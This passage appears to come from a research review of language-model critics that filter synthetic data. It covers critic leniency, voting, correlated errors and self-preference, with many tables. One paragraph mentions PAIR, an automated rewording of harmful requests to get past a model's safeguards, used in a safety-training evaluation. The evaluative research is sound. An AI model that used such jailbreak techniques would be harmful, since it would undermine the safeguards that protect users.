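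This result may not be further support for the critic, because the paper describes consistency filtering in two ways. In one passage it removes flawed output, and in another it is a prompting method that repeats the persona's identity and party during a long simulation. Reminding a model of its party could increase favouritism whether or not the life story is consistent. The step increased average favouritism in all eight comparisons, across two games and two human studies of each. The simulations usually began with too little favouritism, so almost any increase would have brought them closer to the human results.

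### Real people contradict themselves

A rule against code removes almost no variety, because people do not use HTML when they speak. A rule against contradictions is riskier, because truthful people can contradict themselves. *Untested assumptions*, an article on how legal decision-makers judge credibility, describes repeated interviews with refugees who had not had to apply for asylum and had no reason to deceive. Their accounts still differed from one interview to the next, especially in peripheral details. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and those who waited longer between interviews, had more discrepancies. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* similarly reports that accuracy and consistency are not strongly related in eyewitness accounts.

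A filter that treats every discrepancy as a defect may therefore remove some kinds of people more than others. If 10 per cent of real interviewees have severe trauma symptoms, and a critic rejects 30 per cent of their interviews but 10 per cent of everyone else's, their share of the accepted set falls to 8 per cent. Redrawing single answers, as Kang and colleagues did, would keep these people in the collection but make their memories more consistent.

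Kang and colleagues reply that their critic rejects only strict factual inconsistencies and places no limits on what people express. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects* warns that real people are often inconsistent, for reasons including mental illness, dementia and deception, so developers must design such filters with care.

This reply works well for opinions. One of the sample Democrats supports same-sex marriage and lower taxes, and despises "both sides" of politics. A critic that required ideological consistency might have rejected him. The reply also covers people who change their minds or give long answers that never reach a point. It does not cover someone who misremembers a date or the order of two jobs, because those are strict factual inconsistencies, though they are also ordinary human mistakes. Even a simpler rule, which rejects answers that contain new questions, might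 exclude a real person's answer, because people sometimes ask for the interviewer's opinion.

How much this matters depends on whether most contradictions in the generated stories are the base model's mistakes or believable lapses of memory. The critic has only the text to go on, and a mistake about the narrator's home state may look just like a lapse. If most contradictions are mistakes, removing them all makes the collection more realistic on balance, even though a few believable lapses are lost. Most do seem likely to be mistakes here, because the refugees contradicted themselves between interviews, often after a delay, whereas each simulated person gives a single interview. The survey results also fit this view, though only for political attitudes. In a study of memory, trauma or ageing, the same rule could remove what the researchers want to simulate. Running the critic on transcripts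 of real interviews would show how often it rejects real people, and which ones.

### Accepting bad text on purpose

Some developers need flawed examples. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 58,999 chatbot replies, nearly all machine-written, that contain advertisements. Each reply has four scores from 1 to 5, for its relevance to the user's question, its coherence, how effective the advertisement is, and how likely a user is to click on it. Assistant models tend to write replies that are good or poor in every respect. A system trained on such replies to score advertisements could not learn to tell the four qualities apart, so Zhang and colleagues wanted some replies that were, for example, relevant but incoherent.

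For these mixed cases, the program sets target scores in advance. At least one of the first three targets must be 4 or more, and at least one must be 2 or less. The target for clicks stays within a point of the rounded average of those three. The generator writes a reply and scores it in the same output. The program accepts the reply if no score misses its target by more than 0.8 and the average miss is at most 0.5.

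Suppose the targets are 5 for relevance, 2 for coherence, 4 for the advertisement and 4 for clicks. A reply that the generator scores at 4.4, 2.6, 4.2 and 3.8 misses the targets by an average of 0.4, so it passes. A reply with scores of 4.8, 4.5, 4.4 and 4.2 fails because its coherence score is far above the target. The filter rejects the better reply, which no quality rule would do. It also doesn't preserve the generator's own mix of replies, because the developers set the mix through their targets.

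This makes accurate scores even more important, and here the generator scores its own replies. The published prompt for low-quality replies instructs it to write badly and to "Self-evaluate honestly with LOW scores". A low score may therefore reflect that instruction rather than a flaw in the reply.

Human ratings suggest that this happened. Six annotators scored a sample of 684 replies, and their scores for relevance and coherence clustered between 4 and 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that modern models rarely write truly incoherent or irrelevant text, even when pushed to. Some replies were plainly bad, such as one that answered a question about freelance earnings with remarks like "Pakistan has internet access". But the clustering means the filter may have produced far fewer replies with low relevance or coherence than the targets called for.

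For the published labels, Zhang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3.6-Plus, score the replies again instead of using the generator's scores. They then adjusted the new scores to fit the human sample. This makes the labels more accurate, but it cannot add the bad replies that the generator failed to write.

### Judging against a written policy

Developers of safety training can often use a long policy document as the criterion. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an influential method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. It trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering, and it filters the training examples against those rules. According to *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), the method made models harder to trick into unsafe answers and reduced unjustified refusals.

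Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, followed OpenAI's procedure with openly available models. GPT-4o sorted requests from a public dataset into twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime. A model then wrote its reasoning and an answer with the rules for the request's category in its prompt. GPT-4o filtered out low-quality reasoning and answers, leaving 500 examples. The training data left out the rules, so that the model would learn to apply them without seeing them.

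A policy document can list defects to reject and also require the critic to judge quality. A ban on instructions for making a weapon describes a defect. The specifications that Jin and colleagues wrote also include objectives and style guidelines, which require the critic to judge quality. Even a ban may need interpretation. Jin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts itself. A model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would probably refuse, and a critic that applied it literally would reject a helpful answer.

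The researchers compared training on rule-based reasoning with training on reasoning that drew on a short principle and some example cases. The test included PAIR, an automated method of rewording harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers, the smaller Llama 3 model scored 38.4 before training, 33.9 after training on rules and 27.5 after training on cases. Both kinds of training made models less helpful with safe requests, but training on rules reduced helpfulness more. The generator wrote the examples differently for each kind of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter. The answers were graded by GPT-4o-mini, which is closely related to the model that filtered the rule-based examples.

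The more recent *ConsisGuard* (2026) applies a policy to the reasoning as well as the result. It trains a guardrail, a model that decides whether content is safe. A teacher model receives the policy, the content and the correct decision, then writes a rationale. The filter uses two scores, one for whether the rationale applies the policy correctly and one for whether the decision follows from it. A rationale that cites the wrong rule should fail the first test even if it leads to the right decision. Checking the decision alone would reveal little about the rationale, because the teacher is given the correct decision.

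Unlike a general request for quality, a written policy lets people see which rule led to a verdict and argue about it. They can also test the wording before filtering begins. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2023. The model labelled content under a draft policy and explained where its labels differed from human judgements. It then suggested clarifications to the policy.

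## How reliable accept-or-reject verdicts are

A critic can misapply even a clear written policy. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing its verdicts with human judgements or known answers. Many then report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, but accuracy is a poor measure of how well a critic filters when most candidates are good.

### Why accuracy misleads

In the symbols of the purity formula,

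accuracy = pt + (1 − p)(1 − f).

If 925 of 1,000 candidates are good, a critic that accepts every bad candidate loses only 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. The table compares three hypothetical critics on those candidates.

| Critic | Good accepted | Bad rejected | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Lenient | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 94.0% |
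| Even-handed | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 99.1% |

Ranking these critics by accuracy reverses their order by purity. The critic that filters nothing has the highest accuracy, and the one that removes nine tenths of the bad text has the lowest. A developer choosing a critic therefore needs to know t and f separately.

### Fourteen critics and 366 student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured both rates on a task where most candidates were good. They took 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes, often several per program.

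People then judged the comments from six of the models. They counted a comment as valid if it identified a mistake, suggested a better way to write the code, or merely explained the code correctly. They counted it as invalid if its advice was wrong or it referred to code that was not in the program. Labelling the output of five models took about 200 hours, and labels for the sixth, GPT-4, already existed. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 (7.6 per cent) were invalid.

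All 14 models also served as critics of one another's comments. Each critic received the assignment, the student's program, the generator's corrected version, the test results and the comments. It was asked to find the mistakes in the program, compare them with the correction, and then mark each comment as valid or invalid with a short reason.

Most of the critics accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this pattern "agreeableness bias". Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5 per cent, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8 per cent.

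The researchers next tried combining the critics' votes. Under a majority rule, a comment passed if at least 8 of the 14 critics accepted it. Under a "minority veto", it failed if at least four rejected it. The majority rule rejected only 19.2 per cent of invalid comments, and the veto rejected 30.9 per cent. The next table applies the reported rates to the 5,973 labelled comments.

| Rule | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Purity |
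|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Majority of 14 critics | up to 100% | 81% | at most 93.8% |
| Veto by any four critics | 95.5% | 69% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 83.8% | 46.5% | 95.6% |
| All 14 critics must accept | about 58% | at most 29% | about 96% |

The veto improved on the majority rule, but it removed less than a third of the invalid comments. One strict critic achieved higher purity than the four-vote veto but rejected about a sixth of the valid comments. Requiring all 14 critics to accept a comment would still have let through roughly a quarter of the invalid ones, because no critic caught them.

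Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each generator's comments was valid, rather than to filter the comments. They judged each method by its largest error across the six labelled generators. The worst single critic was off by 17.6 percentage points. The majority rule was off by 14.8 points, partly because 9.7 per cent of the verdicts were missing or unusable. After they repaired most of these by matching text, the majority rule's error fell to 4.8 points, and the four-vote veto had an error of 2.8 points.

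A panel can estimate the share of valid comments accurately and still filter badly, because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can cancel out in the estimate. On the labelled comments, the veto wrongly rejected about 250 valid comments and wrongly accepted about 310 invalid ones. Its estimate of the valid share was therefore 93.5 per cent, close to the true 92.4, even though it accepted more than two thirds of the invalid comments. The researchers also needed human labels to find the best number of votes for the veto, which was four.

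Their most accurate estimates came from a regression that treats each generator's valid share and each critic's two rates as unknowns. It finds the values that best fit how often each critic accepted each generator's comments, with human labels for some generators constraining the solution. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one generator made the method as good as the best panel, and labels for five reduced the error on the sixth to 1.2 points.

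The regression corrects an estimate for a whole batch but does not identify which comments to discard, so it cannot raise purity. It also relies on a critic's error rates staying the same across generators, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

### Critics err in both directions

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey of 58 studies found that verifiers used in reinforcement learning can be too strict or too lenient. The survey covers fixed rules and unit tests as well as language models. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance when a model writes "0.5" and the reference is "1/2". Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs.

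Language-model critics lean towards accepting. In a result the survey cites from Cai and colleagues, a critic accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers to the MATH-500 maths problems and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. Some critics accept even text with no content.

There are clear exceptions, and the survey's main example comes from a paper on reinforcement learning with unreliable scores. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) tested two scoring models on 747 correct and 747 wrong answers to school maths problems. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0 per cent of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of the correct ones. The other model, built on Llama 3.1, accepted 21.6 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4 per cent of the correct ones.

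If 60 per cent of candidates were good, these rates would give a purity of 98 per cent with AceMath and 82 per cent with the Llama-based model. The AceMath figure may be too high, because the researchers made the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones. Such mistakes may be easier to detect than a generator's own.

A strict critic can be the worse choice for reinforcement learning, because wrongly rejecting a correct answer discourages the model from giving it. A small Llama model reached 52.5 per cent accuracy after training with scores from AceMath, the stricter critic, and 64.0 per cent with scores from the other critic.

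A critic's leniency also depends on the generator. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the critic, rejected 68 per cent of wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi report this as a fall in the verifier's rejection rate, but Zhou and colleagues compared two different generators and did not follow one generator as it improved. They used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, which limits the effect of differences in difficulty.

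Zhou and colleagues looked at individual cases to explain the gap. Weaker generators often produce contradictions, which give the critic an obvious reason to reject the text. Stronger generators tend to make a mistake early and build an otherwise consistent argument on it.

Critics also wrongly rejected answers because they often solved the problem themselves and compared the candidate's answer with their own, which was more often wrong on hard problems. In the hard group, 39.1 per cent of wrong rejections involved such a mistake.

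### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer models still make both kinds of error. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Reviewers with PhD-level training had judged each proof and marked its errors. The table shows six of the models and the purity each would give if 60 per cent of candidates were valid.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Purity at p = 0.60 |
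|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 82% |

These rates are probably worse than the same critics would achieve on ordinary proofs, because the researchers kept plausible proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts had disagreed and removed those that were easy to judge.

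Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof, but also most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught many more invalid proofs but rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. Almost all of those rejections happened because it was too strict. For example, it treated a conventional omission or unusual notation as a serious error.

Some correct verdicts also had faulty reasons. GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 per cent when Kong and colleagues required it to find the actual error as well as reject the proof. The filter still removes an invalid proof if the critic's reason is wrong, but a critic that rejects one proof for an imaginary flaw may accept another with the same real flaw.

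A critic's leniency can also depend on how it has to give its verdict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to accept or reject solutions to 222 tasks, including software repairs and customer-service operations. The researchers ran the programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included alternative correct solutions and attempts to cheat.

All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21 to 70 per cent of valid solutions and rejected 79 to 96 per cent of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was lenient as a judge of proofs, but its programs accepted only 67.7 per cent of valid solutions while rejecting 86.3 per cent of invalid ones. The task and the form of the verdict both differed, so either or both could explain the difference in strictness.

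Most of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In one customer-service task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a lookup that the task allowed, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions in the hidden tests. The model had tested the program on a sample solution without that lookup and never checked that a complete, correct solution would pass. Such a program correctly rejects every invalid solution, but a filter that used it would keep no examples of the task.

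The accuracy of verdicts also depended on the software around the model. Yin and colleagues scored each set-up by adding its acceptance rate for valid solutions to its rejection rate for invalid ones and subtracting 100. Compared with their scores in the agent program used for the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12.2 points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.6 points lower in OpenAI's Codex. The agent programs differed in prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so error rates measured in one set-up may not apply in another.

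Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether a newer or larger critic is reliably better. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four datasets, with models from two other families for reference. In three of the datasets, the critic had to pick the better of two answers.

A different model came first on each of those three datasets. Increasing Qwen3 from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 46 to 68 per cent on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. On PandaLM, a broader set, its accuracy went from 78 to 77 per cent. No MiniMax release brought a statistically significant change from the one before. A developer who replaces a critic therefore needs to measure error rates again on the intended task, even if the new model is stronger in general.

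A critic may also change its verdict when only the style of a text changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested this on seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The researchers gave each model two answers to a question, one known to be better, and then made a change that should not affect the verdict, such as altering the tone, swapping the order of the answers or adding an invented citation.

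Models sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted these chance changes. They counted a model as biased only if the effect clearly exceeded five verdicts in 100.

Tone had the largest effect on the decision models. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent. The 2026 language models were less biased and rarely changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. That stability may not extend to harder comparisons, since Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts on LLMBar after such a swap.

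A filter that judges one text at a time can't be biased by the order in which two texts are presented, but an emotional tone or a false citation could still bias it. The result is most relevant to very large filtering jobs, where the decision models are attractive because they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models. The decision models' probabilities do not solve the problem, because some models were biased even though they were well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right.

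### Agreement between critics is not accuracy

Human labels are expensive, so developers often check one critic against another. *From Procedures to Permissions*, the November 2026 dataset of agents granting permissions to their helpers, compared its critic, GLM-5.2, with GPT-6 Sol on a random sample of 100 records drawn before filtering. Using the same criteria, the two models gave the same verdict on 91 per cent of the records.

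That is far more than the agreement expected by chance, since two critics that each accepted 65 per cent of records at random would agree on about 55 per cent. The result suggests that switching to GPT-6 Sol would have changed few decisions, which is how the paper first describes the comparison. The paper then also treats it as support for using a language model as the filter, but that conclusion needs further evidence because two critics can agree by making the same mistake.

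Suppose that two critics judge 100 records. Both accept 61 and both reject 30, while GLM-5.2 alone accepts four and GPT-6 Sol alone accepts five. GLM-5.2 therefore accepts 65 records. If all 61 jointly accepted records are good, the purity of its accepted set is at least 94 per cent. If 15 of the 61 have a flaw that both critics miss, its purity is at most 77 per cent. The critics agree on 91 records in either case.

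Agreement between the two critics gives only a minimum number of errors. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong, so the critics made at least nine mistakes between them on this sample. They may have made more, because both can be wrong when they agree. Models trained on the filter's selection were better than models trained on a random one, which is better evidence for the filter but does not give the critic's error rates either.

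Larger groups of critics can also agree on a wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong for 29 of them. If the models had made their errors independently, a unanimous wrong answer would almost never have occurred.

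### When majority voting lowers purity

Developers often try to make verdicts more reliable by asking one critic several times, or several critics, and following the majority. The reasoning comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

The theorem does not apply to a text that the critic usually gets wrong, because voting makes the critic's more common verdict more likely to be the final one, whether it is right or wrong. If a critic accepts a particular bad text 75 per cent of the time, the majority of three verdicts accepts it 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of a very large number almost always does.

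Iyengar derives the exact condition under which this lowers purity. Let t₁ and f₁ be the true and false acceptance rates for one verdict, and tₖ and fₖ the rates for the majority of k verdicts, where k is odd. Purity falls when

fₖ / f₁ > tₖ / t₁,

that is, when voting increases the acceptance of bad texts by a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones. The condition follows from the purity formula, in which the critic's effect depends only on the ratio of t to f. An increase in f alone is not enough, because t may increase more.

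Iyengar's example has a generator that is right 40 per cent of the time. The critic always accepts 90 per cent of the good answers and always rejects the other 10 per cent. It accepts 60 per cent of the bad answers with probability 0.75 each time, and the remaining 40 per cent with probability 0.05. For one verdict, the false acceptance rate is therefore

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47.

Majority voting over repeated verdicts can lower purity, the share of accepted answers that are good. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidates, 400 are good and 600 are bad. On a single verdict, the critic has a 0.75 chance of accepting each of 360 bad answers and rarely accepts the other 240. With one verdict per candidate, it accepts 360 good answers and, on average, 282 bad ones, so purity is 360/642, or 0.561. With three votes, purity falls to 0.541. With a very large number of votes, the critic still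 accepts 360 good answers, but it accepts all 360 bad answers in the first group and none in the second, so purity falls to 360/720, or 0.500.

Voting helps if the critic's errors on good answers follow a different pattern. Suppose the critic accepts each good answer with probability 0.6. A single verdict then accepts 240 of the 400 good answers, while a majority vote over many verdicts accepts all of them. The same 360 bad answers pass as before, but purity rises from 0.460 to 0.526.

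Iyengar tested the condition with published verdicts from eight language-model judges, picking a judge at random for each vote. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, a factor of 1.052, and for correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent, a factor of 1.026. Voting lowered purity on 61 per cent of the problems, but average purity per problem barely changed. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges had accepted the answer, so further votes usually repeated the mistake.

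Voting worked better on the GPQA science questions. Nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7 per cent. Average purity per question rose from 0.569 to 0.638. On both benchmarks, however, always using nine votes gave worse results than one vote per candidate under a fixed budget, because the extra verdicts left less computing power for generating candidates.

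### Correlated errors

The gain from a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Kohli measured this by calculating the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same items. The average across the 36 pairs was 0.391. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

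effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. For the nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, with the same individual error rates, the vote would have been right on about 94 per cent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors, even with access to the correct labels.

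The sentence task may overstate how often critics share real mistakes, because many of the pairs are ambiguous and a label that most people did not choose can still be a reasonable reading. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes, on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

Repeated verdicts from one model can share even more of their errors. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge several times on LLMBar, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. The correlation between a judge's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 1.3. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with five. Panels that mixed different models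 also did worse than they would have if their votes had been independent.

A veto can be useful despite these correlations, because one verdict that finds a real flaw can outweigh several that miss it. Kong and colleagues trained a critic on expert judgements of proofs, had it check each proof eight times, and passed a proof only if all eight verdicts accepted it. On 94 proofs not used in training, the veto raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0 to 85.0 per cent, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4 to 79.4 per cent.

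The eight verdicts on each proof were strongly correlated, so most valid proofs that passed once passed every time. If the verdicts had been independent, only about 19 per cent of valid proofs would have passed all eight checks (0.814⁸), and almost no invalid ones. The correlation also limited the benefit of requiring eight passes, because 15 per cent of invalid proofs passed them all. If 60 per cent of candidates were valid, the rule would raise the share of accepted proofs that are valid from 84 to 89 per cent, but would require up to eight times as many calls to the critic. With only 94 proofs in the test, a few different verdicts could change these figures noticeably.

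## Whether critics favour text from their own model family

In *From Procedures to Permissions*, GLM-5.2 accepted 65 per cent of the records it had generated. That figure alone can't show whether it favours its own text, because a critic may accept its own text often if the text is good or if the critic is lenient with all text.

Suppose a critic accepts 95 per cent of good texts and 25 per cent of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. If 75 per cent of its own texts and 50 per cent of another model's are good, it will accept 77.5 per cent of its own and 60 per cent of the other model's, entirely because more of its own are good.

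Looking only at bad texts removes the effect of quality. Dividing by the critic's error rate on other models' bad texts then removes the effect of general leniency:

self-preference ratio = false acceptance rate on own text / false acceptance rate on unrelated models' text.

The critic in the example has a ratio of 1. If it accepted 50 per cent of its own bad texts, the ratio would be 2. With 60 per cent of candidates good, the purity of its own accepted texts would then fall from 85 to 74 per cent. The ratio covers only bad texts, but a critic may also accept its own good texts more readily.

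### Twelve critics on checkable criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this ratio for yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, the kind a rejection filter uses. Twelve models from five families served as both generators and critics. The researchers excluded text from other models in a critic's family when calculating its error rate on unrelated text.

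The criteria needed known answers, so they came from two benchmarks that a program can grade. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench provided 177 programming problems with 5,685 hidden unit tests. Each instruction or test became one criterion, and the critic had to decide whether the output met it.

The table gives the results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The first three columns of figures are for LiveCodeBench.

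| Critic | Accuracy | Own failures accepted | Unrelated failures accepted | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) |
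| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) |
| Qwen3 30B | 79% | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) |
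| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) |

On code, 8 of the 12 critics were clearly more likely to accept their own failures than those of unrelated models. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 were more likely to do so, but the difference was clear for only 2. The IFEval estimates have wide intervals for the strongest models because these models failed so few instructions. GPT-5 failed only 32 and, as a critic, wrongly accepted 7 of them.

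Clear criteria therefore do not remove self-preference, though they may limit it. In a further test on IFEval with the nine open-weight critics, Pombal and colleagues found a much stronger bias when a critic had to choose the better of two outputs. They suggest that direct comparison helps a critic identify its own text.

### How GPT-5 can be 97 per cent accurate with a ratio of 20

GPT-5's programs failed only 337 tests, and as a critic it wrongly passed 128 of those failures. These mistakes made up less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly 70,000 verdicts it gave on programs from all 12 models. If it had wrongly passed its own failures at the same rate as those of unrelated models, it would have passed about six of them, and its overall accuracy would hardly have changed.

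The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely accepted other models' failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the same share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, 38.0 per cent, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it also accepted 22.3 per cent of unrelated models' failures. A developer who used either model to filter its own output would let through the same share of bad results.

How many errors this lets into the accepted set depends on how often the generator is right. GPT-5's programs passed 94.2 per cent of the tests. If GPT-5 accepted every true pass, 97.7 per cent of its acceptances would be correct, compared with 99.9 per cent if it were as strict with itself as with others. If the generator passed only 60 per cent of tests and the error rates stayed the same, the figures would be 80 and 99 per cent.

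Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of a panel of five critics, each from a different model family. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On GPT-5's code, the ratio fell from 20.15 with GPT-5 as the only critic to 4.18 with the panel. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so its self-preference probably does not explain most of what remained. More likely, GPT-5's mistakes are hard for every critic to spot.

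### Medical answers

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are subjective, so no program can check them. The researchers treated the majority verdict of five models, one from each family, as correct.

By this standard, GPT-5 wrongly credited its own answers 8.3 per cent of the time and those of unrelated models 5.4 per cent of the time, a ratio of 1.54 (1.44–1.64). Llama 4 Maverick wrongly credited its own answers less often than those of others, with a ratio of 0.71. After allowing for each critic's general strictness, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own 10.9. The average effect across all the critics was indistinguishable from zero, because some favoured their own answers and others marked them down.

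These figures depend on verdicts from models that may make the same errors as the critic. When the researchers excluded the critic's family from the reference panel, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. Including GPT-oss-120B in the original panel had hidden some of the bias.

### Are a critic's own mistakes harder for it to see?

A critic may accept its own wrong answer because it can't answer the question correctly, in which case it might accept the same mistake from any source. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this explains most of the self-preference found in earlier studies.

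Those studies had critics choose between two answers, and many counted it as self-preference whenever a critic chose its own answer over a better one. By that measure, a critic that chose at random would look badly biased, because it would pick its own answer half the time even when the other was better.

Roytburg and colleagues proposed a baseline for measuring self-preference. They took questions that the critic had answered wrongly and recorded how strongly it preferred its own answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had it choose again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

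On the MATH-500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54.1 per cent and other models' wrong answers 34.1 per cent, a self-preference of 20.0 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no self-preference, giving its own wrong answers 4.7 percentage points less than other models'.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference originally measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was uneven. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, seven of 11 models still clearly favoured themselves, and Llama 3.3 70B did so by 23.3 points. The models were mostly older, and some results rest on few examples. For example, Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 wrong answers on MATH-500.

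The ratio in the rubric study already compares each critic's errors on its own failures with its errors on other models' failures, so this critique does not mean that 90 per cent of the effect there is spurious. Expressed as a ratio, Qwen2.5-72B's result on MATH-500 would be about 1.6 (54.1 / 34.1), close to the ratios for the two Claude models on code.

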